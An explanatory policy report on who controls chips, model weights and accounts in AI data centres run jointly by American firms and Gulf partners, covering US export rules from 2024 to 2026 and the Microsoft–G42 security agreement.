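# Access controls and shared governance in AI data centres run jointly by American and foreign partners

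## Who controls what in a shared AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialised processors, with the power, cooling and networks they need to work as one machine. Developers use it to train AI models and run them for users. Since 2024, American companies have announced several very large AI data centres outside the United States, with partners that foreign governments own or back. The partners mostly provide land, electricity and money, while the American companies provide advanced AI chips (processors, and servers containing them, that exceed the performance limits in US export rules) and often the software and staff to run them. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study of four deals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, Chavez (2025) describes the result as a hybrid form of sovereignty, in which the host pays for and houses the site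 while American firms keep control of much of what happens inside.

The American government's main fear about these sites is diversion, meaning that controlled chips, computing power or model weights reach a person or use that the rules forbid. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Washington worries most about diversion to China. Announcements of new sites tend to give an owner and a number of megawatts, but neither helps much in judging the risk, because one party rarely controls everything in a data centre.

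An imaginary site that draws 100 megawatts can illustrate this. A local company, the landlord, owns the land and the building. An American cloud company owns the chips and is also the operator, which means it runs the machines day to day. A ministry of the host government rents half the machines and keeps its own AI model on them. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* puts the capacity of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip with everything included. At that ratio, the imaginary site has room for 50,000 chips.

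### The layers, from the ground up

**Land and power.** The landlord can cut the electricity, refuse the operator a second building or end the lease, and nobody in the United States can override those decisions remotely. The landlord has no say in what the machines compute, and the power supply is the same whether the work is for a hospital or a barred customer.

**Building access.** Whoever controls the doors decides who enters and what they take out. The landlord's guards may control the perimeter while the operator controls the locks on the halls inside. According to Chavez, Microsoft has considered a similar arrangement for its partnership with the Emirati company G42, a "vault-within-a-vault" that would isolate chips and model weights both physically and in software. Physical barriers don't stop people from connecting over a network, and local guards will let in the local police.

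**Chip ownership.** Owning the chips lets the operator sell them, move them or borrow against them, within the limits of export law. Ownership alone doesn't give access to the work running on them. If the ministry had bought the chips and hired the operator to run them, it would own 50,000 processors and still be unable to see what another tenant was computing on them. Ownership matters most when the partners fall out. Just Security writes of the Abu Dhabi campus, whose first phase is the Stargate UAE project, that if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented their portions, Washington would have more reason to fear a single national project taking over every chip on the site.

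**Hardware maintenance.** Parts fail all the time on a site this size, and technicians have to replace them. A technician can pull a working processor, record it as dead and send it out with the scrap. They can also remove a disk, or plug in a small device that gives an outsider access later. They cannot read an encrypted disk or influence which customers a server works for.

**Firmware.** This is the low-level software on the chips and circuit boards, which runs before the operating system loads. A person who installs altered firmware can subvert everything that loads afterwards, and wiping the disks will not remove it. Manufacturers therefore sign their firmware cryptographically so that a machine rejects forgeries. But a manufacturer's signature cannot make an operator install the latest security fix, and it gives the manufacturer no view of who is renting the machine. (Remote attestation,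 a signed report from a chip or server, lets a distant party check the machine's identity and the software it started with.)

The **control plane** is the software administrators use to manage a cloud or cluster, and it is separate from the customers' own work. The operator can use it to create accounts, assign computing jobs, change software and shut machines down. Together these powers make up administrative control, and the operator's staff can exercise them from another continent. According to Chavez, the Gulf deals differ sharply in who holds this control. In some of them, American firms manage the cloud services even where a Gulf company owns the building, while the Saudi state company Humain is to run its Nvidia-equipped "AI factories" itself. He argues that problems get harder to spot the further the United States is from the systems where models run. That seems right, though even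 an administrator who can lock a server and see it go offline can't stop someone on site from taking it away.

The ministry also has accounts that control its half of the machines. The operator can limit what these accounts do, but it has trouble knowing who is using them. If an official lends a login to a contractor, and the contractor lends it to a company in Shenzhen, the records will show the company's activity as ordinary work by a ministry user.

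If the ministry alone holds the encryption keys to its stored model, an administrator who copies the files cannot read them. But a machine must decrypt the model to run it, and at that point someone with full control of the machine may be able to read the weights from its memory, unless the hardware isolates that memory. The ministry's keys also do not prevent the operator from switching everything off.

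Encryption keys also matter under US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, defines what its rules cover in *Part 734*. Under those rules, storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if it is encrypted end to end to a set standard, no third party gets the means of decryption, and the owner does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. Anyone who passes on a password or key knowing that this will release controlled material needs the same permission as for passing on the material itself.

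**Customer approval.** The last control is deciding who may use the site. Customer screening (Know Your Customer) means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will compute. The operator can screen the ministry, but if the ministry's contract lets it share capacity with local start-ups, a ministry official screens those start-ups. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, would prefer American companies to be responsible for the biggest foreign sites, but they acknowledge that these companies have limited knowledge of what their customers do.

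### Four different losses

"Diversion" covers several events that have little in common physically. Consider each from the position of an honest guard at the landlord's gate.

Stealing 750 chips in servers that hold eight each would mean taking 94 servers. Each server weighs over 100 kilograms, so the thieves would need a truck that can carry more than nine tonnes. A guard with a list of serial numbers and the authority to open the truck can stop this. Gradual theft through the scrap bin is harder to stop, but the guard can catch that too if someone checks the scrap.

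A Chinese company that is barred from buying the chips could rent 750 of them through a front company. The servers would stay in their racks, and an inspector who counted them would find every one. This is remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who never possesses them. Only the people who approve customers and monitor accounts can notice it.

The third loss is a copy of the ministry's model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about thirteen minutes or carried out on a drive that fits in a coat pocket. The guard might find the drive if he searched everyone who left, but he cannot catch a transfer over the network. Nobody would notice anything missing afterwards, because the original is still there.

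In the fourth case, the host state takes the whole site. The guard can't prevent this, because he answers to a local company, which answers to the state. Just Security treats this as a real possibility if AI becomes so strategically important that Gulf governments feel they must control more of it. The operator could protect its data from abroad by closing accounts and destroying its own keys. The state would still have the building, the power, 50,000 chips and engineers who could try to load other software onto them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think nationalising existing data centres and pooling their chips would not be straightforward, and they would spread chips across several companies to make it harder. They also point out that AI chips last only three to five years, so the threat of refusing the next batch is Washington's strongest tool. That threat works slowly, however, and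 a government that wanted the machines for a single large training run might not care about replacements.

### Access controls

Least privilege is the most basic of the standard measures security engineers use to limit what one insider can do. Each person gets only the powers their job requires, and only for as long as the job lasts. For example, a technician who changes fans gets a badge for one hall and no login, and an administrator who schedules computing jobs cannot export files.

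Some actions, such as moving model weights off the site or creating a new administrator, are too dangerous for one person to take alone. Under two-person approval, the system does not carry out the command until a second person agrees. The protection this gives depends on who the second person is. If both people report to the same boss, it gives little protection against that boss.

Outside engineers sometimes need deep access to fix a fault. In a supervised maintenance session, the operator opens a temporary connection, watches and records what the engineer does, and closes the connection afterwards. If the engineer works on site, an escort stays in the room. An administrator with unrestricted access can usually also delete the evidence of what they did. To prevent this, another party can hold the logs, with each command recorded directly on a computer that the site's own staff cannot alter.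 The logs only help if someone reads them, and tampered firmware may leave no trace in them.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both commit an abuse and hide it. For example, the person who approves customers does not create their accounts, and the person who declares a chip dead does not sign for its scrapping. A shared site can go further than an ordinary one by dividing duties between organisations, with the operator running the control plane, the ministry keeping its own keys, and a third firm storing the logs. This slows repairs and lets more parties delay work during a dispute.

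### Governance

Access controls allow or block an action when someone attempts it. Governance determines who gets an account, what account holders have promised, and what happens to them if they break that promise. Public descriptions of these deals cover governance far more than access controls, but a governance right does little on its own.

A board seat lets a director ask questions and vote, but not log in to the data centre's systems. Microsoft gained a seat on G42's board with a $1.5 billion minority investment in 2024. The two companies also signed a security agreement. Chavez reports that it provides for financial penalties, arbitration in London and a joint compliance committee that should meet every quarter. A committee that meets quarterly can't interrupt a copy that takes thirteen minutes, but it can insist on two-person approval beforehand and make a breach expensive.

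Contracts can also commit a buyer to conditions set by its supplier. Nvidia has told customers that it will no longer sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A buyer that breaks the rule loses future orders, so the rule matters most to buyers who want more chips. Audit rights let an outsider inspect the records, but their value depends on the quality of those records. Licence conditions are promises to the US government, backed by legal penalties. Of these instruments, only agreements between states apply directly to the host government, which could seize the site. One proposed agreement would create a "data embassy", placing data in a foreign building under American jurisdiction. When the Gulf deals were announced in 2025, Just Security could not establish whether officials had adopted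 the proposal.

Governance can also fail through what Chavez calls drift, without anybody breaking a rule. He imagines a Gulf operator with 100,000 licensed chips that adds a few thousand more, then some cooling, then another building. Each step looks compliant, but the operator ends up with a site that no American official ever assessed.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

Unlike most countries' laws, US export rules still apply to a product after it has left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over all goods of American origin "wherever located". It also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that are the product of specified American technology or software, or of factories that depend on it. The claim over foreign-made goods matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

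Two later events can therefore need permission: a reexport, which is a shipment of the chip from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within the same country. American law would therefore apply if the operator sold 100 servers to another local company. On a plain reading, seizure by the host state is also an in-country transfer, though the state seems very unlikely to apply for permission.

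An export licence is permission from BIS for a given shipment or recipient, often with conditions on security, use and reporting. Items under US jurisdiction do not always need one; it depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, which help determine the licence requirements and exceptions that apply. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and exports to countries in Group A:5 are eligible for more exceptions.

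Licence requirements for advanced AI chips depend on more than the destination's country group. In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5 through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips there, except for government agencies and companies on an approved list. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for these chips wherever it is located.

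A validated end user is a recipient that BIS has approved in advance, so shipments to it need no separate licence. In 2024 BIS extended this status to data centres that accept audits and reporting requirements. By October 2025 no Gulf company appeared to have it, which Chavez attributes to either the demanding terms or a preference for custom deals. He also doubts that validation or licence conditions tell the US government much about how a site allocates its computing power.

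For years the law barely covered that question. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was a service, not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In May 2025 it warned that a licence might be necessary where a provider knew it was helping a company from a D:5 country or Macau to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (BIS, 2025). The warning applied to chips already installed abroad and, separately, to any American who supported such training.

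The broader change, a BIS rule on remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips destined for any data centre in the world that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The companies covered are those headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or owned from there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The front company at the imaginary site would exceed it with 1.5 per cent of the machines. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a site starts serving such a customer after the chips have arrived. The rule's legal basis is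 open to argument because BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it needed one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Model weights, by contrast, have lost the control created specifically for them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that the AI Diffusion Rule introduced this control in January 2025. BIS never enforced the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the rule was formally rescinded in November. Protecting weights from being copied in thirteen minutes now depends largely on contracts, licence conditions and the operator's own access controls.

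Enforcement abroad depends on the host government's cooperation. American law authorises BIS to check a buyer before granting a licence and to verify afterwards that the goods are where they should be, but BIS undertakes to act consistently with local law as far as possible. Its officials need the host government's cooperation to enter a data centre. Once inside, they can count the servers, but they need the operator's records to learn who has been using them. If the host government doesn't cooperate, BIS can refuse future licences or put the company on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements, but neither step recovers the chips already exported.

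## The US government's written security conditions for foreign data centres, 2024 and 2025

BIS has little power over chips once they are abroad, so it has tried to set the terms before they leave. It wrote two rules that did this for data centres in general. In October 2024 it extended validated end user status to them, but did not specify most of the security standards. In January 2025, in the last full week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which specified them and limited how much computing power could go to most of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

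No foreign site had to meet the full set of conditions, but they are probably still the most detailed public statement of how the US government wants American chips guarded abroad. The private deals that followed provide much less public detail.

### The programme of October 2024

BIS had long run a validated end user programme for factories and laboratories in China and India. The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) added a branch for data centres in any country where advanced AI chips needed a licence, apart from the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. Either the data centre or a company that wanted to ship to it could apply. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments examined the request. If they approved it, BIS sent a letter that listed the permitted items and any conditions.

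The officials also considered whether the host government had given Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. BIS warned interested companies that their own government would have to approach the Commerce and State departments to give these assurances. Without that cooperation, even a well-run company would probably not have been approved.

Most of the application was descriptions and plans. Applicants had to explain who owned them and what business they did with governments, armed forces and anyone on the Entity List. They described the guards and locks at each location, their network and their training in export law. They also submitted a "technology control plan", with an estimate of how much computing power each use would need, which officials could compare with actual usage later.

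After approval, the site's operator reported to BIS twice a year on its stock of chips, its use of computing power, and what each customer did with its share. These reports covered remote access as well as theft, but the operator wrote them. A front company that rented 750 chips would appear in the report under whatever name and purpose it had given the operator. BIS could send officials to check the records on site, but they would find the same name and purpose there.

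An approved data centre company could use the chips only at its "own facility", a restriction that would have mattered for sites with several owners. The older branch of the programme also allowed a facility over which the end user "demonstrates effective control", but BIS left those words out of the data centre version. The operator at the imaginary 100-megawatt site rents its building from a local landlord, so it might reasonably have wondered whether it qualified. An approved company could move chips only between its own approved locations, so it could not pass them to another company in the same country.

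### What the Diffusion Rule added

The Diffusion Rule set requirements, whereas the 2024 programme had asked for plans. BIS put the requirements in a 19-paragraph supplement to the export regulations (Supplement No. 10 to Part 748).

| | Programme of October 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | A description for each location | No windows in server areas; a roving guard patrol at all hours, or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response |
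| Logical access (through accounts and networks) | A policy on employees' access; for cloud companies, a process for managing tenants' identities | Controls at the FedRAMP High level, plus nine named extras; logs of usage |
| Staff vetting | A personnel security plan | A vetting plan for everyone with access; a programme against insider threats |
| Suppliers | A plan to keep out Chinese equipment and vendors | No dependence on advanced chips or network equipment from companies based in Macau or a D:5 country |
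| Customers | A list of current and potential customers, then twice-yearly reports on their use | Continuing checks on end users; responsibility for preventing barred uses |
| Chip accounting | Twice-yearly inventory, with dates of receipt | Twice-yearly count for each facility, including chips lost, broken, moved or resold |
| Incidents | A plan for investigating and reporting them | 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering in transit; notice to BIS of any unmet requirement |
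| US inspections | On-site reviews by officials | Audits of records and facilities; a yearly certificate from an outside assessor |

The only cybersecurity requirement in the text of the 2024 rule was a "cybersecurity plan". In its explanation of the rule, BIS mentioned "relevant NIST standards" (those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology) without naming one. The Diffusion Rule named NIST 800-53, the institute's general catalogue of security controls, and required a level of security consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP High is the strictest level in the US government's scheme for approving cloud services for its own agencies. The nine extra controls included access based on a person's role, guards on duty at all times, and staged attempts to get past the building's entrances.

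A foreign data centre would have had to protect itself roughly as a cloud company does when it holds sensitive federal data. An assessor would have had to confirm this every year. The assessor had to be a firm that FedRAMP recognised and that had already certified a provider at the High level. Outside assessment is a real improvement on plans that applicants write about themselves. But an assessor of security controls has no particular reason to notice a front company, because a front company with a valid account doesn't violate those controls.

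Some of the building requirements came from a Defense Department code for facilities that hold classified intelligence. The 15-minute response time would be fast enough to stop thieves loading 94 servers onto a truck, but it would do little to stop someone sending out a copy of the ministry's model, which takes 13 minutes and sets off no perimeter alarm.

BIS also required "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but didn't explain what these might be. A company can't prevent its host government from sending police to seize the chips. BIS separately required hardware and software that detects and defeats tampering, which might slow down anyone who tried to restart the machines after a seizure.

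The staff rules were based on past employers and did not mention nationality. BIS wanted companies to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, army or intelligence service based in Macau or a D:5 country, or for a party on the Entity List. People who had worked for ordinary companies from those places needed extra vetting. The rules would therefore deny unescorted access to an Emirati who had once worked for a Chinese ministry, but not to a Chinese engineer with no such history. As worded, this test applied to people entering the data centre. BIS required a vetting plan for people who only log in remotely but gave no specific test for them, which is odd, since someone with an administrator's account can do more damage than someone with a badge.

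The ownership test matters more for the Gulf cases. BIS borrowed it from the manual for companies that hold American classified information, which covers ownership, control or influence from any foreign country. BIS narrowed the test to influence connected with Macau or a D:5 country, so an owner controlled by the Emirati or Saudi state would not have failed on that ground. The owner would still have had to report Chinese shareholders and joint ventures with Chinese companies, follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology, and have no ties, including joint research, to "military end users".

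The 2025 Diffusion Rule was less strict about suppliers than the 2024 regulation. The 2024 regulation called for a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin, which read literally would include fans and cables, although BIS's explanation of the rule mentioned only "prohibited" technology and vendors. The 2025 condition covered advanced chips, networking equipment and products on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security threats.

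The chip count helped prevent theft of chips passed off as scrap, because BIS wanted companies to account for every failed chip and to have disposal procedures that someone else could verify.

### Conditions for model weights

The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing. The threshold rose as openly published models improved, because BIS was not trying to protect capabilities that anyone could already download. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws, the control exempted any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model's capability.

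Validated companies had to give these weights the highest rating on the federal scale for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and store them on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. They also had to examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights and limit its data rate to what it needed to function. If that rate would still let someone extract the whole model within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, such as one that returns the model's answers to questions.

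This is strict for the ministry's one-terabyte model. Spreading a terabyte over six months allows about 63 kilobytes a second, some 20,000 times slower than the 10-gigabit link that copies the model in thirteen minutes. A busy service that answers questions in text can exceed 63 kilobytes a second, so it would need the narrow interface, which would give its users answers without giving them the weights. An administrator's ordinary file connection can carry the weights, so it would have to stay below that speed or be shut off. No other provision in either rule deals as directly with theft by copying.

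BIS also limited where validated companies could store the weights. They could store them in the United States and 18 listed allies. They could also store them in any other country except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided that the facility met the main security paragraphs and that its owner or operator had its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or a listed ally. The imaginary site would have passed because an American company runs it, even if the ministry had owned every chip. BIS evidently accepted an American operator in place of an American owner.

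Training had tighter limits than storage. Without BIS's permission, a validated company could not train a covered model outside the listed countries, or rent out capacity for that purpose to a company based outside them. It could adapt an existing model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training. These limits did not apply to running a finished model for customers.

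### Universal and national status

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. One exception let companies from 18 listed allies receive chips at home without a licence. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union.

In the rest of the world, excluding Macau and the D:5 countries, a buyer could get up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance each year without a licence. That was nearly 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the conversion used for the remote-access rule. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national allocation of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 49,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its allocation doubled. BIS would refuse further applications once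 a country had used up its allocation.

A company that wanted to build on a larger scale needed validated status. BIS split this into two kinds.

Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, describes the status as a single authorisation for data centres that own their computing capacity. The holder did not have to apply again for each country, but it had to notify BIS of a new data centre 180 days before sending chips there and give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

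National status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from most of the world. It depended on an arrangement between the host government and the United States, and a company could lose its status if either side ended it. According to a White House fact sheet of January 2025, national status would let a company buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

Under the rule in AGORA's copy, the owner of the chips applied for authorisation, but if a different company operated them, that company needed its own authorisation, which would have complicated many joint projects. Suppose the ministry bought the 50,000 chips at the imaginary site and hired the American cloud company to run them. Read literally, the rule would have required both to hold national status, even if the American company already had universal status. The requirement makes sense because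 the owner can sell the chips and the operator can let people use them, so a promise from only one of them would not cover both risks. The landlord, who owns neither the chips nor the accounts, needed no status, although the applicant had to tell BIS about other parties it relied on to meet the conditions.

### Where a company could put one million chips

A company with universal status could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

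An American company that owned one million identical chips would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and the allies together. It could place up to 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to place all 250,000. A French company with the same number of chips would face the 25 and 7 per cent limits, but would not have to keep any chips in the United States.

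BIS measured these limits in processing performance, so the mix of chips matters. If half of the million chips are twice as fast as the others, the fleet has the processing power of 1.5 million slow chips. Seven per cent of that is 105,000 slow chips, or 52,500 fast ones. A company that placed only its slower chips in one Gulf state could therefore keep more than a tenth of all its chips there without exceeding the 7 per cent limit.

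The limits were tight compared with what followed. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 70,000 chips need 140 megawatts, a small fraction of the 5 gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. To fill that campus with 2.5 million of its own chips and stay within 7 per cent, one company would have needed nearly 36 million equally powerful chips worldwide. Several companies could have shared the campus, each using its own 7 per cent allowance, but each would have had to own about thirteen times as much computing power elsewhere as it installed there, which tied expansion in the Gulf to expansion at home.

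The percentages covered chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, but not chips it rented from a local owner. The local owner would have needed a licence or status of its own and been subject to its own ceiling, so renting would not have been an easy way around the limit.

### The objections, and the rescission

Nvidia criticised the rule on the day it came out, arguing that BIS was controlling technology already common in ordinary computers and that this would not improve American security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the caps would push countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India towards Chinese suppliers. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

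Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, which helps explain the European complaint. A French company could import chips for a site in Lyon under the exception for allies, but it needed a licence or validated status for a large site in Warsaw, although both cities are in the single market. The country allocation was also crude. Luxembourg and India, which were both off the list, had the same basic allocation of 790 million units.

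The rule's defenders answered some of these objections. The Biden administration pointed out that most orders were too small to need a licence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the rule and wanted the limit for unlicensed orders lowered, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones. Supporters also doubted that China could replace American chips abroad while its factories were struggling to supply buyers at home. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it depended on how long the shortage lasted, and capping chip sales to Poland doesn't obviously help keep chips out of China.

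The argument was mostly about the caps. Someone could reject a limit of 7 per cent per country and still want an outside assessor to check a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but BIS stopped enforcing the caps and the assessment requirement together. BIS said in its announcement of 13 May 2025 that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

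Because of their timing, the security conditions were never tested in practice. According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but a year to meet the paragraphs on baseline security, protection of weights and staff vetting. Those paragraphs would have started to apply in January 2026. Nobody knows how many companies in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could have met them, or what compliance would have cost.

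### A worldwide requirement that BIS did not enforce

BIS left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations in May 2025. For the next year and a half, their text required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and readers had to check BIS's announcements to learn where the requirement applied.

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether an older requirement still applied. The older one dated from November 2023 and covered companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or owned from there. BIS explains in its guidance of May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the worldwide one for the more powerful class of chips. The guidance, issued a year after BIS announced the end of enforcement, confirmed that the older requirement still applied. BIS added that genuine data centre operators who otherwise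 followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

In the Federal Register notice for the July 2026 UAE rule, BIS acknowledged that the requirement was worldwide as written. It said it enforced the requirement only for destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies anywhere with parents in China or another D:5 country. The same rule moved the UAE to A:5, which should have ended enforcement for the UAE as a destination. BIS therefore said separately that it would keep enforcing the requirement there against recipients it had not exempted.

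BIS rewrote the regulation to name the UAE for a second, less powerful class of chips. For the most powerful chips, it kept the existing wording and relied on its statement of what it would enforce. In practice, the same rule therefore applied to an unlisted company in Dubai and a Chinese subsidiary in Warsaw, but not to a Polish company in the same city. BIS could have changed this by publishing another notice, which was a risk for anyone investing in a data centre that takes years to pay for itself.

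This lasted until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

### Whether the programme was ever used

*New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (Crosby and López-Casero, 2024) noted that BIS's list of validated end users included no data centres when the data centre programme opened. The list in the Federal Register had eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, all under the older branch. BIS expected ten applications under the new branch. A year later Chavez could find no Gulf company with the status. There may be approvals in other regions or after October 2025, but there is no sign that the programme became the normal route for large projects. When BIS decided to exempt Emirati recipients from individual licences, it wrote a separate list for them.

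The programme nevertheless remained in the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* shows the application requirements there in June 2026, and its *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows the full list of security conditions still there on 26 August. The November rescission should have removed Supplement No. 10, because the Diffusion Rule created it. The programme itself came from the separate rule of October 2024, so it may well survive in its original form, with its plans and unnamed NIST standards.

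BIS promised a replacement, and its 2026 measures cover some of the same subjects. The November remote-access rule has the widest reach, but it governs who uses the chips and does not limit how many a country may have. The published text of the UAE rule contains no counterpart to the FedRAMP High requirement or the speed limit on model weights. For an American company building there with a local partner, any such conditions would have to come from its own contracts or from private agreements between the two governments.

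## Microsoft and G42: a security agreement between two companies

The best-known private contract that sets such conditions is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between Microsoft and G42, the state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi. They announced it in April 2024, six months before BIS opened validated end user status to data centres. Despite the name, no government is a party to it. The companies have not published the text, and most of what is known about its terms comes from interviews that their executives and American officials gave in the first few weeks after the announcement.

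### The deal of April 2024

Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. According to Microsoft's announcement, G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. G42 also gained the right to sell Microsoft services that run on advanced AI chips.

The Biden administration arranged much of the deal to keep Chinese suppliers out of the Gulf, according to *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a New York Times report from the day of the announcement, carried by Deccan Herald. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security. Smith told an interviewer that the American government had given Microsoft "strong encouragement" to go ahead (Taipei Times, 2024). American officials worried about G42 partly because its chair,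 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its ruler. They were also concerned about the company's links with China, which had recently led a House committee to ask the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on it.

Raimondo said the agreement did not authorise any transfer of chips or AI models, so Microsoft still needed export licences. In a second phase, which the companies left for later, Microsoft might give G42 sensitive technology such as model weights.

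Each company gives security assurances to its own government, which is presumably why they called the agreement "intergovernmental". At the time, the two governments had no agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report based on an interview with Smith. One advantage of an agreement between companies is that it can cover their work in other countries. Microsoft executives mentioned Turkey and Egypt as places where the partners might take their technology. The first joint project outside the UAE was in Kenya, where a promise from the Emirati government about sites on its own soil would not have applied.

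### The known terms

In November 2025 Microsoft published an account of its investments in the UAE that lists the areas the agreement covers, but the press reports from 2024 are more specific.

| Subject | Term | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Both companies meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity and physical security | Microsoft |
| Technology transfer | G42 follows US rules, including later changes to them | Free Malaysia Today |
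| Customers | G42 checks who uses Microsoft's technology and does not let Chinese firms train AI models with it | Free Malaysia Today |
| Surveillance | G42 may not use the technology for surveillance | Deccan Herald |
| Other governments and armies | G42 needs permission before it shares technology with them | Deccan Herald |
| Chinese equipment | G42 stops using Huawei's telecoms equipment | Deccan Herald |
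| Checks | Microsoft may audit G42's use of its technology | Deccan Herald |
| Breaches | Microsoft may impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | Free Malaysia Today |

The promise to meet American standards is hard to assess because Microsoft does not name them. In 2024 there was hardly a standard for customer screening, since regulators had proposed a rule for cloud companies but had not adopted it. The reported ban on Chinese customers covers only training AI models, so a Chinese company running a finished model for its users would not obviously break it.

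The surveillance ban is a demanding condition for G42. According to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the Emirati firm DarkMatter took part in years of hacking and monitoring of journalists and activists, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it after a scandal in 2019. No public source defines what counts as surveillance under the agreement. A network of street cameras that counts cars could also track a person home with little change to the computing involved.

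It is also odd that the ban appears only in press reports. Microsoft's account and the Emirati side's, the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans to invest*, both mention "responsible AI" but not surveillance. The ban may well come under "responsible AI".

G42 needs permission before it shares technology with another government or an army, according to the New York Times, which did not specify whose. CSIS, relying on earlier press reporting, names Microsoft. If that is right, an American company can veto a state-backed Emirati company's sharing of technology with armies, perhaps including the UAE's own.

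### Who would enforce it

Because disputes go to arbitration in London, Microsoft would not have to sue G42 in the UAE, where the company's chairman is the national security adviser. Microsoft also told Reuters that it could seize G42's assets in many countries if G42 broke the agreement. In theory, this is a stronger remedy than BIS's threat to withhold future goods.

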